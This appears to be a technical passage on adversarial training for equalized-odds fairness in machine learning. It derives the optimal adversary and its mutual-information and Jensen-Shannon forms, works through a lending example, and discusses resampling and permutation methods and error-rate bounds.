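J(D) = Σ P(z,ŷ,y) log D(z|ŷ,y),

where the sum runs over all groups, scores and labels. For continuous scores, an integral replaces the sum over ŷ. A sufficiently flexible adversary can choose its probabilities separately for each pair (ŷ,y), so the problem splits into many small ones.

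For one such pair, write D_z for the probability assigned to group z. The adversary must maximise Σ_z P(z,ŷ,y) log D_z while keeping Σ_z D_z equal to one. The standard method for a constraint of this kind adds it to the formula with an unknown factor ν, the Lagrange multiplier:

L = Σ_z P(z,ŷ,y) log D_z + ν (1 − Σ_z D_z).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each D_z is zero:

P(z,ŷ,y)/D_z − ν = 0, so D_z = P(z,ŷ,y)/ν.

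The probabilities add up to one only if ν = Σ_z P(z,ŷ,y) = P(ŷ,y). The best adversary is therefore

D*(z|ŷ,y) = P(z,ŷ,y)/P(ŷ,y) = P(z|ŷ,y).

For each score and label, the best adversary outputs the true share of each group among people with that score and label. This maximizes the adversary's objective because the logarithm is concave. Any other adversary has a higher loss, and the excess is the average KL divergence of its probabilities from the true ones.

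Substituting D* into J gives

max J = Σ P(z,ŷ,y) log P(z|ŷ,y) = −H(Z|Ŷ,Y) = I(Z;Ŷ|Y) − H(Z|Y).

The last step uses the definition I(Z;Ŷ|Y) = H(Z|Y) − H(Z|Ŷ,Y), so the best adversary's loss is H(Z|Ŷ,Y). Zhang and colleagues also use this conditional entropy in their guarantee of equalized odds.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence appears when Bayes' rule rewrites the adversary's answer:

P(z|ŷ,y) = P(z|y) P(ŷ|z,y) / P(ŷ|y).

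The logarithm of the right side is log P(z|y) plus log [P(ŷ|z,y)/P(ŷ|y)]. Averaged over the population, the first part is −H(Z|Y). The second part is

Σ_y P(y) Σ_z P(z|y) KL(P(Ŷ|z,y) ‖ P(Ŷ|y)).

For a given label y, the distribution P(Ŷ|y) is the mixture of the groups' score distributions with weights P(z|y), so the inner sum is their JSD. Hence

I(Z;Ŷ|Y) = Σ_y P(y) JSD_y,

where JSD_y compares the groups' scores among people with label y and weights each group by its share of those people. Roh and colleagues prove this result with the same Lagrange argument.

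With a perfect adversary, the predictor's problem becomes

minimise E[ℓ(Ŷ,Y)] + λ I(Z;Ŷ|Y) − λ H(Z|Y).

The last term depends only on the data, so it doesn't affect which predictor is best. Training minimises the prediction loss plus λ times the information that the score adds about the group. Roh and colleagues add the entropy term back to the adversary's objective so that its maximum equals this information.

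If the adversary only estimates this information, a developer could try to calculate it directly. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) does so for labels and groups that take a limited number of values, using observed frequencies in place of an adversary.

### Checking the formula on the loan example

Suppose the lender's model produces only two scores. The 112 approved applicants, of whom 64 repaid, all get a score of 0.571. The 88 refused applicants, of whom 16 repaid, all get 0.182. The best adversary's probabilities are then the group shares in each row of this table:

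| Label and score | People in group 0 | People in group 1 | D* for group 0 | D* for group 1 | Adversary's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid, 0.571 | 48 | 16 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.5623 |
| Repaid, 0.182 | 12 | 4 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.5623 |
| Defaulted, 0.571 | 8 | 40 | 0.167 | 0.833 | 0.4506 |
| Defaulted, 0.182 | 32 | 40 | 0.444 | 0.556 | 0.6870 |

Among repayers, the score does not change the adversary's prediction. Among defaulters, a high score raises the probability of group 1 from 2/3 to 5/6, and a low score lowers it to 5/9.

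The rows contain 64, 16, 48 and 72 people. Weighting the losses by these numbers gives the adversary an average loss of 0.58037 nats, so the maximum of J is −0.58037.

For the other side of the equation, the divergences already calculated from the loan table are zero among repayers and 0.04411 nats among defaulters. Defaulters make up 60% of applicants, so I(Z;Ŷ|Y) = 0.6 × 0.04411 = 0.02647 nats. Subtracting H(Z|Y), which is 0.60684 nats, gives −0.58037, as required.

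### What the fairness weight does

If the prediction loss is a cross-entropy, both parts of the objective are in nats, and λ is the exchange rate between them. With λ = 2, removing 0.01 nats of group information lowers the objective if it adds less than 0.02 nats of prediction loss.

Suppose the lender can equalize the false positive rates only by giving the high score to more defaulters in group 0. The next table compares three versions of its model, each with its two scores adjusted to match the actual repayment rates.

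| Defaulters in group 0 with the high score | Prediction loss | I(Z;Ŷ\|Y) | Objective, λ = 1 | Objective, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 40 (20%) | 0.5910 | 0.0265 | 0.6175 | 0.6440 |
| 14 of 40 (35%) | 0.6092 | 0.0061 | 0.6153 | 0.6215 |
| 20 of 40 (50%) | 0.6250 | 0 | 0.6250 | 0.6250 |

The objective columns leave out the constant λ H(Z|Y). The middle version is the best of the three for both values of λ. Halving the gap between the groups, from 30 percentage points to 15, removes more than three quarters of the information and raises prediction loss by about 0.9 nats per nat removed. Closing the rest of the gap raises prediction loss by about 2.6 nats per nat removed, so equalized odds is the best of the three only if λ is above about 2.6.

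For small gaps, the information is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so a gap of a few percentage points adds only a tiny penalty. If a difference between the groups improves accuracy, a finite λ will usually leave some of it in place.

Xu studies the trade-off in general, measuring a predictor's usefulness as I(Ŷ;Y) and its violation of equalized odds as I(Z;Ŷ|Y). When scores match the actual rates, as in the table, the cross-entropy loss equals H(Y) − I(Ŷ;Y), so the two measures correspond to the two parts of the objective. The frontier is the greatest possible usefulness at each level of violation. Xu proves that it is concave if the developer may choose at random between predictors and reveal which one was chosen. Each further reduction of the same size in the violation then lowers usefulness by at least as much as the one before. Mixing two deterministic predictors can come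 arbitrarily close to any point on this frontier.

Without randomness, the frontier can have dents. Minimising a weighted sum can't find a predictor inside a dent for any λ, because some predictor on the edge of the dent always has a lower total. A developer who raises λ gradually may therefore see the result jump from one compromise to a very different one.

For some problems, a classifier can be both as accurate as possible and independent of Z. Louppe and colleagues show that, when the adversary is not given the label, the objective has a lower bound that only such a classifier can reach. If none exists, λ sets the compromise between accuracy and independence. In one particle-physics experiment, they chose λ based on the statistical significance of a possible discovery. Z was pileup, the extra collisions that a detector picks up at the same time. At λ = 10 the classifier was less accurate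 but less sensitive to pileup, and the significance improved.

The same λ has different effects for different fairness targets. The equalized odds penalty multiplies the divergence among repayers by their share of applicants, which is 0.4 in the loan data. The equal opportunity penalty gives that divergence a weight of 1, because the adversary trains only on repayers. Switching to equal opportunity without changing λ therefore puts 2.5 times as much weight on the divergence among repayers.

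### Several groups and small groups

The derivation also holds for more than two groups. Roh and colleagues combine several protected attributes into one, so that sex and race, for example, become a single attribute with a value for each combination. The adversary then outputs one probability per combination.

Suppose three groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of repayers, and a lender approves 80%, 80% and 50% of them. The overall approval rate is 74%. The best adversary assigns the groups probabilities of 54%, 32% and 14% after an approval, and 38%, 23% and 38% after a refusal. The first two groups keep their ratio of five to three in both cases because the lender approves them equally often. The divergence is 0.034 nats and is due entirely to the third group's lower approval rate.

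Small groups have little influence on the penalty, because the JSD weights each group by its share of the people with a given label. For two equally large groups with approval rates of 20% and 50%, the divergence is 0.051 nats. If the group with the 20% rate makes up only 5% of the people, the divergence falls to 0.009 nats, although its members face the same disadvantage.

A developer can counter this by weighting each training example in the adversary's loss in inverse proportion to the number of people with the same group and label. The groups then count equally within each label. With a perfect adversary, the penalty is still zero exactly when equalized odds holds, but a violation that affects a small group produces a larger penalty than it would without the weights.

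### Attaching the adversary to a hidden layer

In many versions of the method, the adversary reads a hidden layer of the predictor's network instead of the score. Let R stand for the numbers in that layer. The same algebra applies with R in place of Ŷ, and a perfect adversary adds the penalty λ I(Z;R|Y). If the network computes Ŷ from R alone, then

I(Z;R|Y) = I(Z;Ŷ|Y) + I(Z;R|Ŷ,Y).

The last term is the group information that the hidden layer contains and the score does not. The hidden-layer penalty is therefore never smaller than the output penalty, and it can be much larger. Suppose the last hidden layer contains a score that satisfies equalized odds and also a copy of Z, which the output layer ignores. An adversary at the hidden layer then identifies everyone's group, even though one at the output learns nothing new.

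If a hidden layer is independent of Z, so is every output computed from it alone. *FairITR* (Chen, Qian and Chen, 2026) uses this fact in a method that recommends one of several treatments, such as combinations of stroke drugs, from a person's characteristics. The method targets demographic parity, so its adversary receives the last hidden layer but no label. Following the GAN proof, the paper finds that the objective equals −log 4 + 2 JSD under the best adversary. At the minimum, the groups have equal hidden-layer distributions and therefore equal distributions of recommended treatments, whatever the output layer. This guarantee would fail if a later layer also received Z.

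The formula in *FairITR* gives the two groups equal weight, but the loss that trains the adversary is an average over people. The two agree only if the groups are equally large. For unequal groups, the training loss corresponds to a JSD weighted by group size, which is zero in the same cases as the equally weighted JSD. *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for prices.

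Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Fairness Divide*, apply the same algebra to equal opportunity in networks that classify members of a social graph. Their adversary receives the hidden layer only for people with Y = 1, and its best value is 2 JSD − 2 log 2. They add a second adversarial term that does not use the label, to pursue demographic parity as well. Together, these conditions still do not constrain false positive rates, as the lender's original decisions show.

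The strongest reason to use the hidden layer is that other people may train their own classifiers on it. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, imagine a data owner who sells representations to companies. Some of these companies care only about accuracy, and others may want to discriminate. The owner can't inspect every classifier they train, so the protection has to be in the representation.

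Their adversary receives the representation and the label, and its objective uses average absolute errors instead of logarithms, with equal weight on every combination of group and label. They prove that the best adversary's score on this objective is at least the equalized odds gap of any binary classifier built on the representation, where the gap is the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates. The proof constructs an adversary from the classifier. If the classifier approves defaulters more often in group 1, the adversary can guess group 1 for every approved defaulter and group 0 for every refused one. Its advantage over chance then equals the gap in false positive rates. The same construction among repayers gives the gap in false negative rates, and the best adversary scores at least as high as this one.

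Madras and colleagues call an adversary with access to the representation strictly more powerful than the output adversary of Zhang and colleagues. This is true when considering all classifiers that someone might build on the representation, but for a single deployed classifier, the score and the label are enough to detect any violation of equalized odds. Louppe and colleagues likewise note that the adversary could read an intermediate layer but doesn't need to.

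*FairITR* gives a different reason. A hidden layer usually has more dimensions than the output, which may give training more flexibility to remove group information and keep what is useful for the decision. The hidden-layer condition is stricter, so it can't allow a more accurate fair predictor, and the claim can only be about how easy training is. The experiments in *FairITR* remove the adversary but do not move it to the output, so they do not test this claim.

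The stricter condition need not reduce accuracy either, because a flexible network could finish computing a fair score before the layer that the adversary reads and pass on only that score. But this would make the layer useless for most other tasks, which defeats the purpose of sharing it. Madras and colleagues therefore allow an additional network that tries to reconstruct the original features from the representation and the protected attribute, to preserve other information. A developer who will deploy one classifier and share none of its hidden layers has little reason to add this complexity and can attach the adversary to the output.

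## Choosing which joint distributions the adversary compares

An adversary can measure violations of equalized odds by guessing a person's group. A developer can instead train the adversary to tell which of two samples a record came from, as in a GAN. The developer must then choose what each record contains and how to draw the samples. These choices determine whether the resulting Jensen-Shannon divergence can reach zero and how heavily it penalises a given violation.

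### The value of a two-sample comparison

Let P and Q be the distributions of the two samples, with equally many records from each. For a record s, let D(s) be the probability the adversary assigns to s having come from P. The adversary maximises

V(D) = E_P[log D(s)] + E_Q[log(1 − D(s))].

A single record s contributes P(s) log D(s) + Q(s) log(1 − D(s)). Goodfellow and colleagues use the fact that a log t + b log(1 − t) is largest at t = a/(a + b), where its derivative, a/t − b/(1 − t), is zero. The best adversary is therefore

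D*(s) = P(s) / [P(s) + Q(s)].

With M = ½P + ½Q, the denominator is 2M(s). Substituting D* into V gives

V(D*) = E_P[log (P/2M)] + E_Q[log (Q/2M)]

= −2 log 2 + KL(P‖M) + KL(Q‖M)

= −log 4 + 2 JSD(P,Q).

The constant −log 4, about −1.386, is the value of V when the adversary always outputs one half. The adversary's average cross-entropy per record is −V/2, so the best adversary's loss is log 2 − JSD(P,Q). This holds for any P and Q, including all the pairs below.

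### Comparing the groups' scores and labels

A natural choice is to compare pairs (Ŷ,Y) from group 1 with pairs from group 0, so that P is P(Ŷ,Y|Z=1) and Q is P(Ŷ,Y|Z=0). If the groups are equally large, this is the same as the attribute-prediction task, because identifying which distribution a pair came from means identifying its group. If the groups differ in size, drawing equally many pairs from each gives the smaller group more influence than it has in the population.

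The divergence between these distributions is zero only if the groups match in both scores and labels. Matching labels means equal base rates, which the predictor can't change. To separate this part, let B be the group of a pair drawn with equal probability from either sample. The JSD is the information that the pair gives about B, and the chain rule for mutual information splits it:

JSD = I(B;Ŷ,Y) = I(B;Y) + I(B;Ŷ|Y).

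Written as divergences, this is

JSD = JSD(P(Y|Z=1), P(Y|Z=0)) + Σ_y m(y) JSD_y,

where m(y) is the average of the two groups' shares of people with label y. JSD_y compares the groups' scores among people with that label, and gives group z the weight P(y|z)/[2m(y)].

The first term is a lower bound that depends only on the base rates. If both groups contain people with each label, the second term is zero exactly when equalized odds holds.

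Suppose the base rates are 0.5 in group 0 and 0.2 in group 1. The mixture has a base rate of 0.35, and the floor is

H(0.35) − ½[H(0.5) + H(0.2)] = 0.6474 − ½(0.6931 + 0.5004) = 0.0507 nats,

where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability p. A perfect predictor and a constant one both satisfy equalized odds, so both have a divergence of about 0.051 nats. The best adversary's value is −1.285 in both cases.

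The adversary also remains more accurate than a coin toss. It can guess group 0 for every positive label and group 1 for every negative one, which is right for 50% of group 0 and 80% of group 1, or 65% on average. Its accuracy therefore won't fall to 50%, and the JSD won't reach zero, however long training runs. Training still has the right target because the floor is a constant, and the divergence above the floor is the useful measure of progress.

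Dropping Y from the records removes the floor but changes the target, because the adversary then compares P(Ŷ|Z=1) with P(Ŷ|Z=0). The perfect predictor's scores have the same distribution as the labels, so its divergence is 0.051 nats, while the constant predictor's is zero. Suppose the objective is the cross-entropy plus λ times the adversary's value, and the groups are equally large. The constant predictor with a score of 0.35 has a prediction loss 0.647 nats higher than the perfect predictor's and an adversarial term 0.101λ lower, so its total is lower when λ is above about 6.4.

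The floor is fixed only if the labels are. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2018), in *FairGAN*, train a generator to produce artificial people, with both features and labels, for each group. One adversary compares the generated groups with each other, and another compares the generated data with real data. The generator can equalise the groups' base rates because it also produces the labels, but the result then differs from real data in which the base rates are unequal. With weight λ on the fairness comparison, the value under the best adversaries is

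−(1 + λ) log 4 + 2 JSD(real, generated) + 2λ JSD(group 1, group 0).

The paper notes that the two divergences cannot both reach zero. (Its theorem misprints the constant as −(2 + λ) log 4, which does not affect the minimum.) A developer who trains a predictor on fixed labels does not face this conflict over the base rates, because the predictor cannot change them.

### Drawing labels from one distribution

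A developer can remove the floor and keep the label by sampling the same mix of labels from both groups. *FairGAN+* (2019), a later paper by the same researchers, adds a classifier and a third adversary that compares the classifier's predictions between groups. For equalized odds, the formula for this adversary's value samples a label y from the overall distribution P(Y), then a person with that label from group 1 for the first average and group 0 for the second.

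The adversary now compares P(y)P(ŷ|y,Z=1) with P(y)P(ŷ|y,Z=0). The label alone gives no information about the sample, so I(B;Y) is zero, and the chain rule leaves

JSD = Σ_y P(y) JSD(P(Ŷ|y,Z=1), P(Ŷ|y,Z=0)).

The two groups have equal weights within each label. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two joint distributions is zero exactly when equalized odds holds. Perfect and constant predictors both satisfy equalized odds, so both bring the adversary's value to its minimum of −log 4.

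The generator in *FairGAN+* takes a label and a group as inputs, which makes it easy to request any combination. Real data come with whatever labels each group has. To imitate the matched sample, the developer must give each person in group z with label y the weight

w(z,y) = P(y) / P(y|z)

when averaging over that group. For the base rates above and equally large groups, the weights are:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
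|---|---|---|
| Group 0, base rate 0.5 | 0.35/0.5 = 0.70 | 0.65/0.5 = 1.30 |
| Group 1, base rate 0.2 | 0.35/0.2 = 1.75 | 0.65/0.8 = 0.81 |

The weighted share of positive labels is then 0.35 in both groups. The developer can get the same effect without weights by repeatedly choosing a label with probability P(y) and drawing one person with that label from each group. Both procedures apply only to the adversarial term, so the prediction loss still uses the original data.

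*FairBalance* (2021) has no adversary and reweights the training examples before the classifier learns from them. It derives a condition on the weights that is necessary for equalized odds, and another that is sufficient for a weaker criterion, a zero average odds difference in the training data, which means that the gaps in true and false positive rates average to zero. In the adversarial method, the weights only balance the comparison, and the adversary still has to detect any difference between the groups' scores.

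Label matching also gives a small group as much influence as a large one within each label, but it adds noise. In the loan example, the 20 repayers in group 1 each get a weight of 2 and together make up 40% of that group's sample. If a combination of group and label has no members, weighting cannot make up for the missing data.

The adversary must still receive the label. Suppose 35% of the matched sample has a positive label, and group 1's true positive rate is 13 percentage points lower than group 0's while its false positive rate is 7 points higher. These differences cancel in the overall approval rate because 0.35 × 13 = 0.65 × 7, so an adversary that receives only yes-or-no decisions cannot detect them. *FairGAN+* calls the real label an essential input for equalized odds.

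### Replacing the attribute with a resampled one

Romano, Bates and Candès (2020), in *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes*, compare the data with an artificial version that satisfies equalized odds by construction. For each person, they draw a synthetic group label Z̃ from P(Z|Y), which depends on the person's true label but not on the predictor's score. The adversary is trained to distinguish records with real group labels, (Ŷ,Z,Y), from records with synthetic ones, (Ŷ,Z̃,Y).

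In the loan example, three quarters of repayers and one third of defaulters belong to group 0, so resampling gives each repayer Z̃ = 0 with probability 3/4 and each defaulter Z̃ = 0 with probability 1/3. Of the lender's 48 approved defaulters, 8 belong to group 0, but resampling assigns 16 of the 48 to that group on average. The difference is evidence that approval depends on the group even among people with the same label.

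Proposition 1 of the paper states that (Ŷ,Z,Y) and (Ŷ,Z̃,Y) have the same distribution if and only if Ŷ and Z are independent given Y. To prove it for variables with a countable set of values, note that Z̃ depends on nothing but Y and fresh randomness. For every predictor,

P(Ŷ=ŷ, Z̃=z, Y=y) = P(ŷ|y) P(z|y) P(y).

The real records have the distribution

P(Ŷ=ŷ, Z=z, Y=y) = P(ŷ,z|y) P(y).

Equalized odds means that P(ŷ,z|y) = P(ŷ|y) P(z|y), so if it holds, the two right sides are equal. Conversely, if the distributions match, dividing both right sides by P(y) for each label that occurs gives the same equation. Romano and colleagues write out the first direction and call the second immediate.

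The same two distributions also appear in the attribute-prediction form. The information I(Z;Ŷ|Y) is the KL divergence of the real records from the resampled ones:

I(Z;Ŷ|Y) = KL(P(Ŷ,Z,Y) ‖ P(Ŷ,Z̃,Y)).

The resampling method replaces this KL divergence with a JSD. Its best adversary assigns a record the probability

D*(ŷ,z,y) = P(z|ŷ,y) / [P(z|ŷ,y) + P(z|y)]

of being real. For an approved defaulter in group 1, the two probabilities on the right are 5/6 and 2/3, so the answer is 5/9.

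The next table gives the JSD in nats under each comparison for four sets of decisions in the loan example.

| What the adversary compares | Original decisions | After refusing 24 more defaulters in group 1 | Perfect classifier | Approving everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Ŷ,Y) in the two groups | 0.1128 | 0.0863 | 0.0863 | 0.0863 |
| (Ŷ,Y) in the two groups, labels matched | 0.0304 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
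| (Ŷ,Z,Y) and (Ŷ,Z̃,Y) | 0.0069 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ŷ alone in the two groups | 0 | 0.0295 | 0.0863 | 0 |

The first three comparisons give their lowest values for the three sets of decisions that satisfy equalized odds. The last comparison gives the original decisions a perfect result because it measures demographic parity.

The resampled JSD is small because half of each mixture consists of the real records. For small violations, it is about a quarter of I(Z;Ŷ|Y), which is 0.0265 nats for the original decisions. The adversary's value contains twice the JSD, so λ must be about twice as large as in the attribute-prediction form to have the same effect on a small violation. The ratio changes for large violations. For the employer that hired only qualified people from one group and only unqualified people from the other, I(Z;Ŷ|Y) is 0.693 nats and the resampled JSD is 0.216 nats. A developer who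 switches between these forms should retune λ.

### Losses and estimates for the resampling method

The adversary minimises the cross-entropy

L_D = −average of [log D(Ŷ,Z,Y) + log(1 − D(Ŷ,Z̃,Y))].

Romano and colleagues train the predictor on the same kind of loss with the two answers swapped:

L_swap = −average of [log D(Ŷ,Z̃,Y) + log(1 − D(Ŷ,Z,Y))].

For a weight μ between 0 and 1, the predictor minimises (1 − μ) times its prediction loss plus μ times L_swap and a further penalty described below. Dividing the objective by 1 − μ shows that μ = 0.9 corresponds to a fairness weight λ of 9.

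A programmer should work from the published version of the algorithm. The preprint by Romano and colleagues omits the minus signs from both adversarial losses but still specifies gradient descent on those losses. Following it literally would train the adversary to give wrong answers.

Swapping the answers is not quite the same as subtracting L_D from the predictor's objective. Subtraction gives the min-max game, in which the best adversary contributes −log 4 + 2 JSD. The swapped loss instead equals

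log 4 + KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P) − 2 JSD(P,Q)

under the best adversary, with P and Q the distributions of the real and resampled records. This is also lowest only when P = Q. Goodfellow and colleagues recommended a similar change for GAN generators, because the original loss gives a weak gradient when the adversary confidently rejects the generated samples.

The distribution P(Z|Y) is usually unknown, so the developer estimates it from the training data. With a few groups and a yes-or-no label, counting is enough. Romano and colleagues mainly consider numerical outcomes, such as a person's use of medical services, where few people have exactly the same Y. For two groups they apply Bayes' rule:

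P(Z=1|Y=y) = P(y|Z=1)P(Z=1) / [P(y|Z=1)P(Z=1) + P(y|Z=0)P(Z=0)].

They estimate the densities P(y|z) with a kernel method, which smooths the observed outcomes into a curve. For a continuous attribute such as age, they suggest quantile regression, which estimates, for example, the ages below which 10%, 20% and 30% of people with a given outcome fall. The developer can then draw synthetic ages from the estimated distribution.

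An error in this estimate raises the minimum value of the JSD, but the minimum is still reached exactly under equalized odds, provided the estimated distribution Q(z|y) gives a positive probability to every group that occurs with label y. The chain rule splits the JSD into two terms. The first measures the difference between the distributions of (Z,Y) and (Z̃,Y), which the predictor can't change. The second compares P(Ŷ|z,y) with P(Ŷ|y) and, under this condition on Q, is zero exactly when equalized odds holds.

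The floor can still make training harder. If the lender drew Z̃ from the overall group shares, ignoring Y, the floor would be 0.022 nats, more than three times the divergence that the original decisions produce with correct resampling. A real adversary has limited capacity and might learn mostly the irrelevant difference that produces the floor.

Romano and colleagues also add a penalty that doesn't depend on the adversary, because adversarial training can be unstable and sensitive to its settings. The penalty is the size of

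cov(Ŷ,Z) − cov(Ŷ,Z̃),

multiplied by μ and a second weight γ. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Under equalized odds the two covariances are equal in the population, by Proposition 1. With a correctly resampled attribute, their difference equals the average covariance between Ŷ and Z among people with the same label. The lender's original decisions have no such covariance among repayers and a covariance of 0.067 among defaulters, so the difference is 0.6 × 0.067 = 0.04.

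A covariance difference of zero does not guarantee equalized odds. Suppose the lender refuses 8 more repayers and 6 more defaulters in group 1. It now approves 40% of repayers in group 1, compared with 80% in group 0, and 42.5% of defaulters in group 1, compared with 20% in group 0. The covariances within the two labels have opposite signs and cancel, so the penalty falls from 0.04 to zero even though the decisions have become less fair to repayers in group 1. The penalty can steady training, but the adversary has to detect violations of this kind.

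The covariance penalty also lacks the JSD's protection against a poor estimate of P(Z|Y). If the synthetic attribute has the wrong relation to Y, the covariances can differ even when the predictor satisfies equalized odds, and the penalty then pushes the predictor away from that condition.

With two groups and a yes-or-no label, resampling has little advantage over attribute prediction, which needs no synthetic data. A developer who uses it anyway can reduce the noise by averaging log(1 − D(ŷ,z,y)) over both groups with weights P(z|y), instead of drawing one Z̃ per person. Resampling is more useful when Z is continuous, such as age or income, because its adversary still only has to do binary classification, while an attribute-prediction adversary would have to estimate a whole probability density. The resampled attribute is also the basis of a statistical test for equalized odds in finished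 models.

### Several attributes and continuous attributes

Treating attributes one at a time can miss discrimination against combinations of them. Suppose an employer has equally many qualified applicants in each combination of sex and age group, and hires only the young men and the older women. The true positive rate is 50% for each sex and for each age group, but it is zero for young women and older men. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering. To rule it out, Z must contain all the attributes together.

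P(Z|Y) is difficult to estimate when Z combines several attributes. Two sexes, five racial categories and six age bands make 60 combinations, and many of them may have few members for a given label. Mixing categorical and continuous attributes requires a still more complicated model. Lai and Guan (2024), in *FairICP*, avoid this estimate by using inverse conditional permutation (ICP), which shuffles the attributes observed in the data.

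An ordinary shuffle would destroy the relation between Z and Y, which the synthetic data must keep. An earlier method, conditional permutation, therefore makes some shuffles more likely than others. Let π be a permutation that gives person i the attributes of person π(i). Conditional permutation chooses π with probability proportional to

∏ᵢ P(Z_π(i)|Yᵢ).

All of a person's attributes move together, so the shuffled data contain exactly the same combinations as the original data, however poor the estimate of P(Z|Y). But the probabilities of the permutations still depend on that estimate. Lai and Guan remove it with Bayes' rule:

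P(Z_π(i)|Yᵢ) = P(Yᵢ|Z_π(i)) P(Z_π(i)) / P(Yᵢ).

Multiplied over everyone in the sample, the factors P(Z_π(i)) give the same product for every permutation, because a shuffle only changes their order. The factors P(Yᵢ) don't depend on π at all. Both products cancel when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one, and the method can choose π with probability proportional to

∏ᵢ P(Yᵢ|Z_π(i)).

This requires a model that predicts Y from Z. Y is usually a single number or category, so an ordinary regression or classification model is enough, even if Z contains many attributes of different types.

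A case with two people shows how the shuffle works. Suppose Y is the share of a loan that a borrower repays. A 30-year-old repaid 90% and a 60-year-old repaid 50%. A regression model gives these densities:

| | Repaid 90% | Repaid 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Age 30 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Age 60 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Leaving the ages in place has weight 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5, and swapping them has weight 1.5 × 2.0 = 3. The method therefore swaps the ages with probability 3/3.5, or 86%. For a large sample, Lai and Guan use an algorithm that processes many such pairs in parallel.

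Training then follows the resampling method. In each round, the program creates a new shuffled copy of the attributes, updates the adversary to distinguish real from shuffled records, and updates the predictor. Lai and Guan subtract the adversary's loss from the predictor's objective, so their version is the min-max game whose value is −log 4 + 2 JSD.

By their theorem, equalized odds makes the real and shuffled data match in distribution. The theorem does not include the converse, which fails for a sample of one person because the only permutation leaves the attributes in place. In a large sample, a shuffled attribute behaves much like a fresh draw from P(Z|Y), so Proposition 1 implies that a violation of equalized odds will produce a difference the adversary can learn.

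The inverse step matters most when Y is continuous. If Y is a yes-or-no label, a developer can shuffle whole sets of attributes among people with Y = 1, and separately among people with Y = 0. This preserves the relation between Z and Y and requires no model of either variable, however many attributes Z contains. Rare combinations of attributes are still a problem, because the adversary has few real examples from which to learn that the predictor treats people with those combinations differently.

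## What a low value of the objective guarantees

If even the best possible adversary cannot get its loss below H(Z|Y), the predictor satisfies equalized odds exactly. In practice, training uses a limited adversary and a finite sample, and usually stops before the divergence reaches zero. These limits weaken the guarantee, in some respects by an amount a developer can calculate.

### The exact guarantee

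Zhang and colleagues show in Proposition 3 that if an adversary receives Ŷ and Y, and the lowest cross-entropy it can reach is no lower than H(Z|Y), then Ŷ and Z are independent given Y.

The proof is by contradiction. If Ŷ depended on Z given Y, then I(Z;Ŷ|Y) = H(Z|Y) − H(Z|Ŷ,Y) would be positive. An adversary that assigns each group a probability equal to its true share among people with the same score and label has average loss H(Z|Ŷ,Y), which would then be below H(Z|Y). This contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for a continuous attribute, with densities in place of probabilities.

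Such a score gives both groups the same true and false positive rates at any common threshold. A lender that uses a different threshold for each group can make the rates unequal again.

The converse fails. Suppose the lender's model gives three scores, with these numbers of applicants:

| Score | Repayers, group 0 | Repayers, group 1 | Defaulters, group 0 | Defaulters, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
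| 0.8 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 4 | 32 | 64 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, so its decisions satisfy equalized odds. With a threshold of 0.7, it approves 60% of repayers in group 0 but only 20% in group 1. I(Z;Ŷ|Y) is 0.032 nats for the score, more than the 0.026 nats for the lender's original decisions. A lender that checked only the 0.5 threshold would not find the disparity until it raised the threshold.

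### From a small divergence to a small gap in error rates

When the divergence is small but not zero, Pinsker's inequality limits how far apart the error rates can be. It uses the total variation distance TV(P,Q), the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event:

KL(P‖Q) ≥ 2 TV(P,Q)².

Take the people with label y, and let π be group 1's share of them. P₀ and P₁ are the two groups' score distributions, T is the distance TV(P₀,P₁), and M = (1 − π)P₀ + πP₁ is the mixture. Subtracting the mixture from each distribution gives

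P₀ − M = π(P₀ − P₁) and P₁ − M = (1 − π)(P₁ − P₀),

so P₀ is at distance πT from the mixture and P₁ is at distance (1 − π)T. Applying Pinsker's inequality to both parts of the Jensen-Shannon divergence gives

I(Z;Ŷ|Y=y) = (1 − π) KL(P₀‖M) + π KL(P₁‖M)

≥ 2T² [(1 − π)π² + π(1 − π)²] = 2π(1 − π)T².

A score above the threshold is one particular event, so the gap in rates is at most T. Hence

rate gap at label y ≤ √( I(Z;Ŷ|Y=y) / [2π(1 − π)] ).

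The bound holds at once for all thresholds that are the same for both groups. For the lender's original decisions, the divergence among defaulters is 0.0441 nats and π is 2/3. The gap in false positive rates can therefore be at most 31.5 percentage points, and the actual gap is 30.

Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, proved a bound of this kind for demographic parity. They start from the information that a hidden representation contains about the group, and limit the difference in approval rates for any classifier built on that representation. Their inequality is sharper than Pinsker's, but they bound the difference in rates by the full sum of |P₀ − P₁| over all outcomes, which is twice the total variation distance. For small divergences their bound is therefore twice as wide as it needs to be. They also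 cover more than two groups by applying the triangle inequality through the mixture. With total variation distance, the same approach limits the gap between groups i and j to

√( ½ I(Z;Ŷ|Y=y) × (1/πᵢ + 1/πⱼ) ),

where πᵢ and πⱼ are their shares of the people with label y.

The adversary's overall loss gives only the average divergence over labels. Since I(Z;Ŷ|Y) is the sum of P(y) I(Z;Ŷ|Y=y) over labels y, the divergence at one label can be as large as I(Z;Ŷ|Y)/P(y). The next table shows the largest possible rate gap, in percentage points, for different values of the average.

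| I(Z;Ŷ\|Y), in nats | Label 50%, group 50% | Label 50%, group 5% | Label 5%, group 50% | Label 5%, group 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20.0 | 45.9 | 63.2 | no limit |
| 0.001 | 6.3 | 14.5 | 20.0 | 45.9 |
| 0.0001 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 14.5 |

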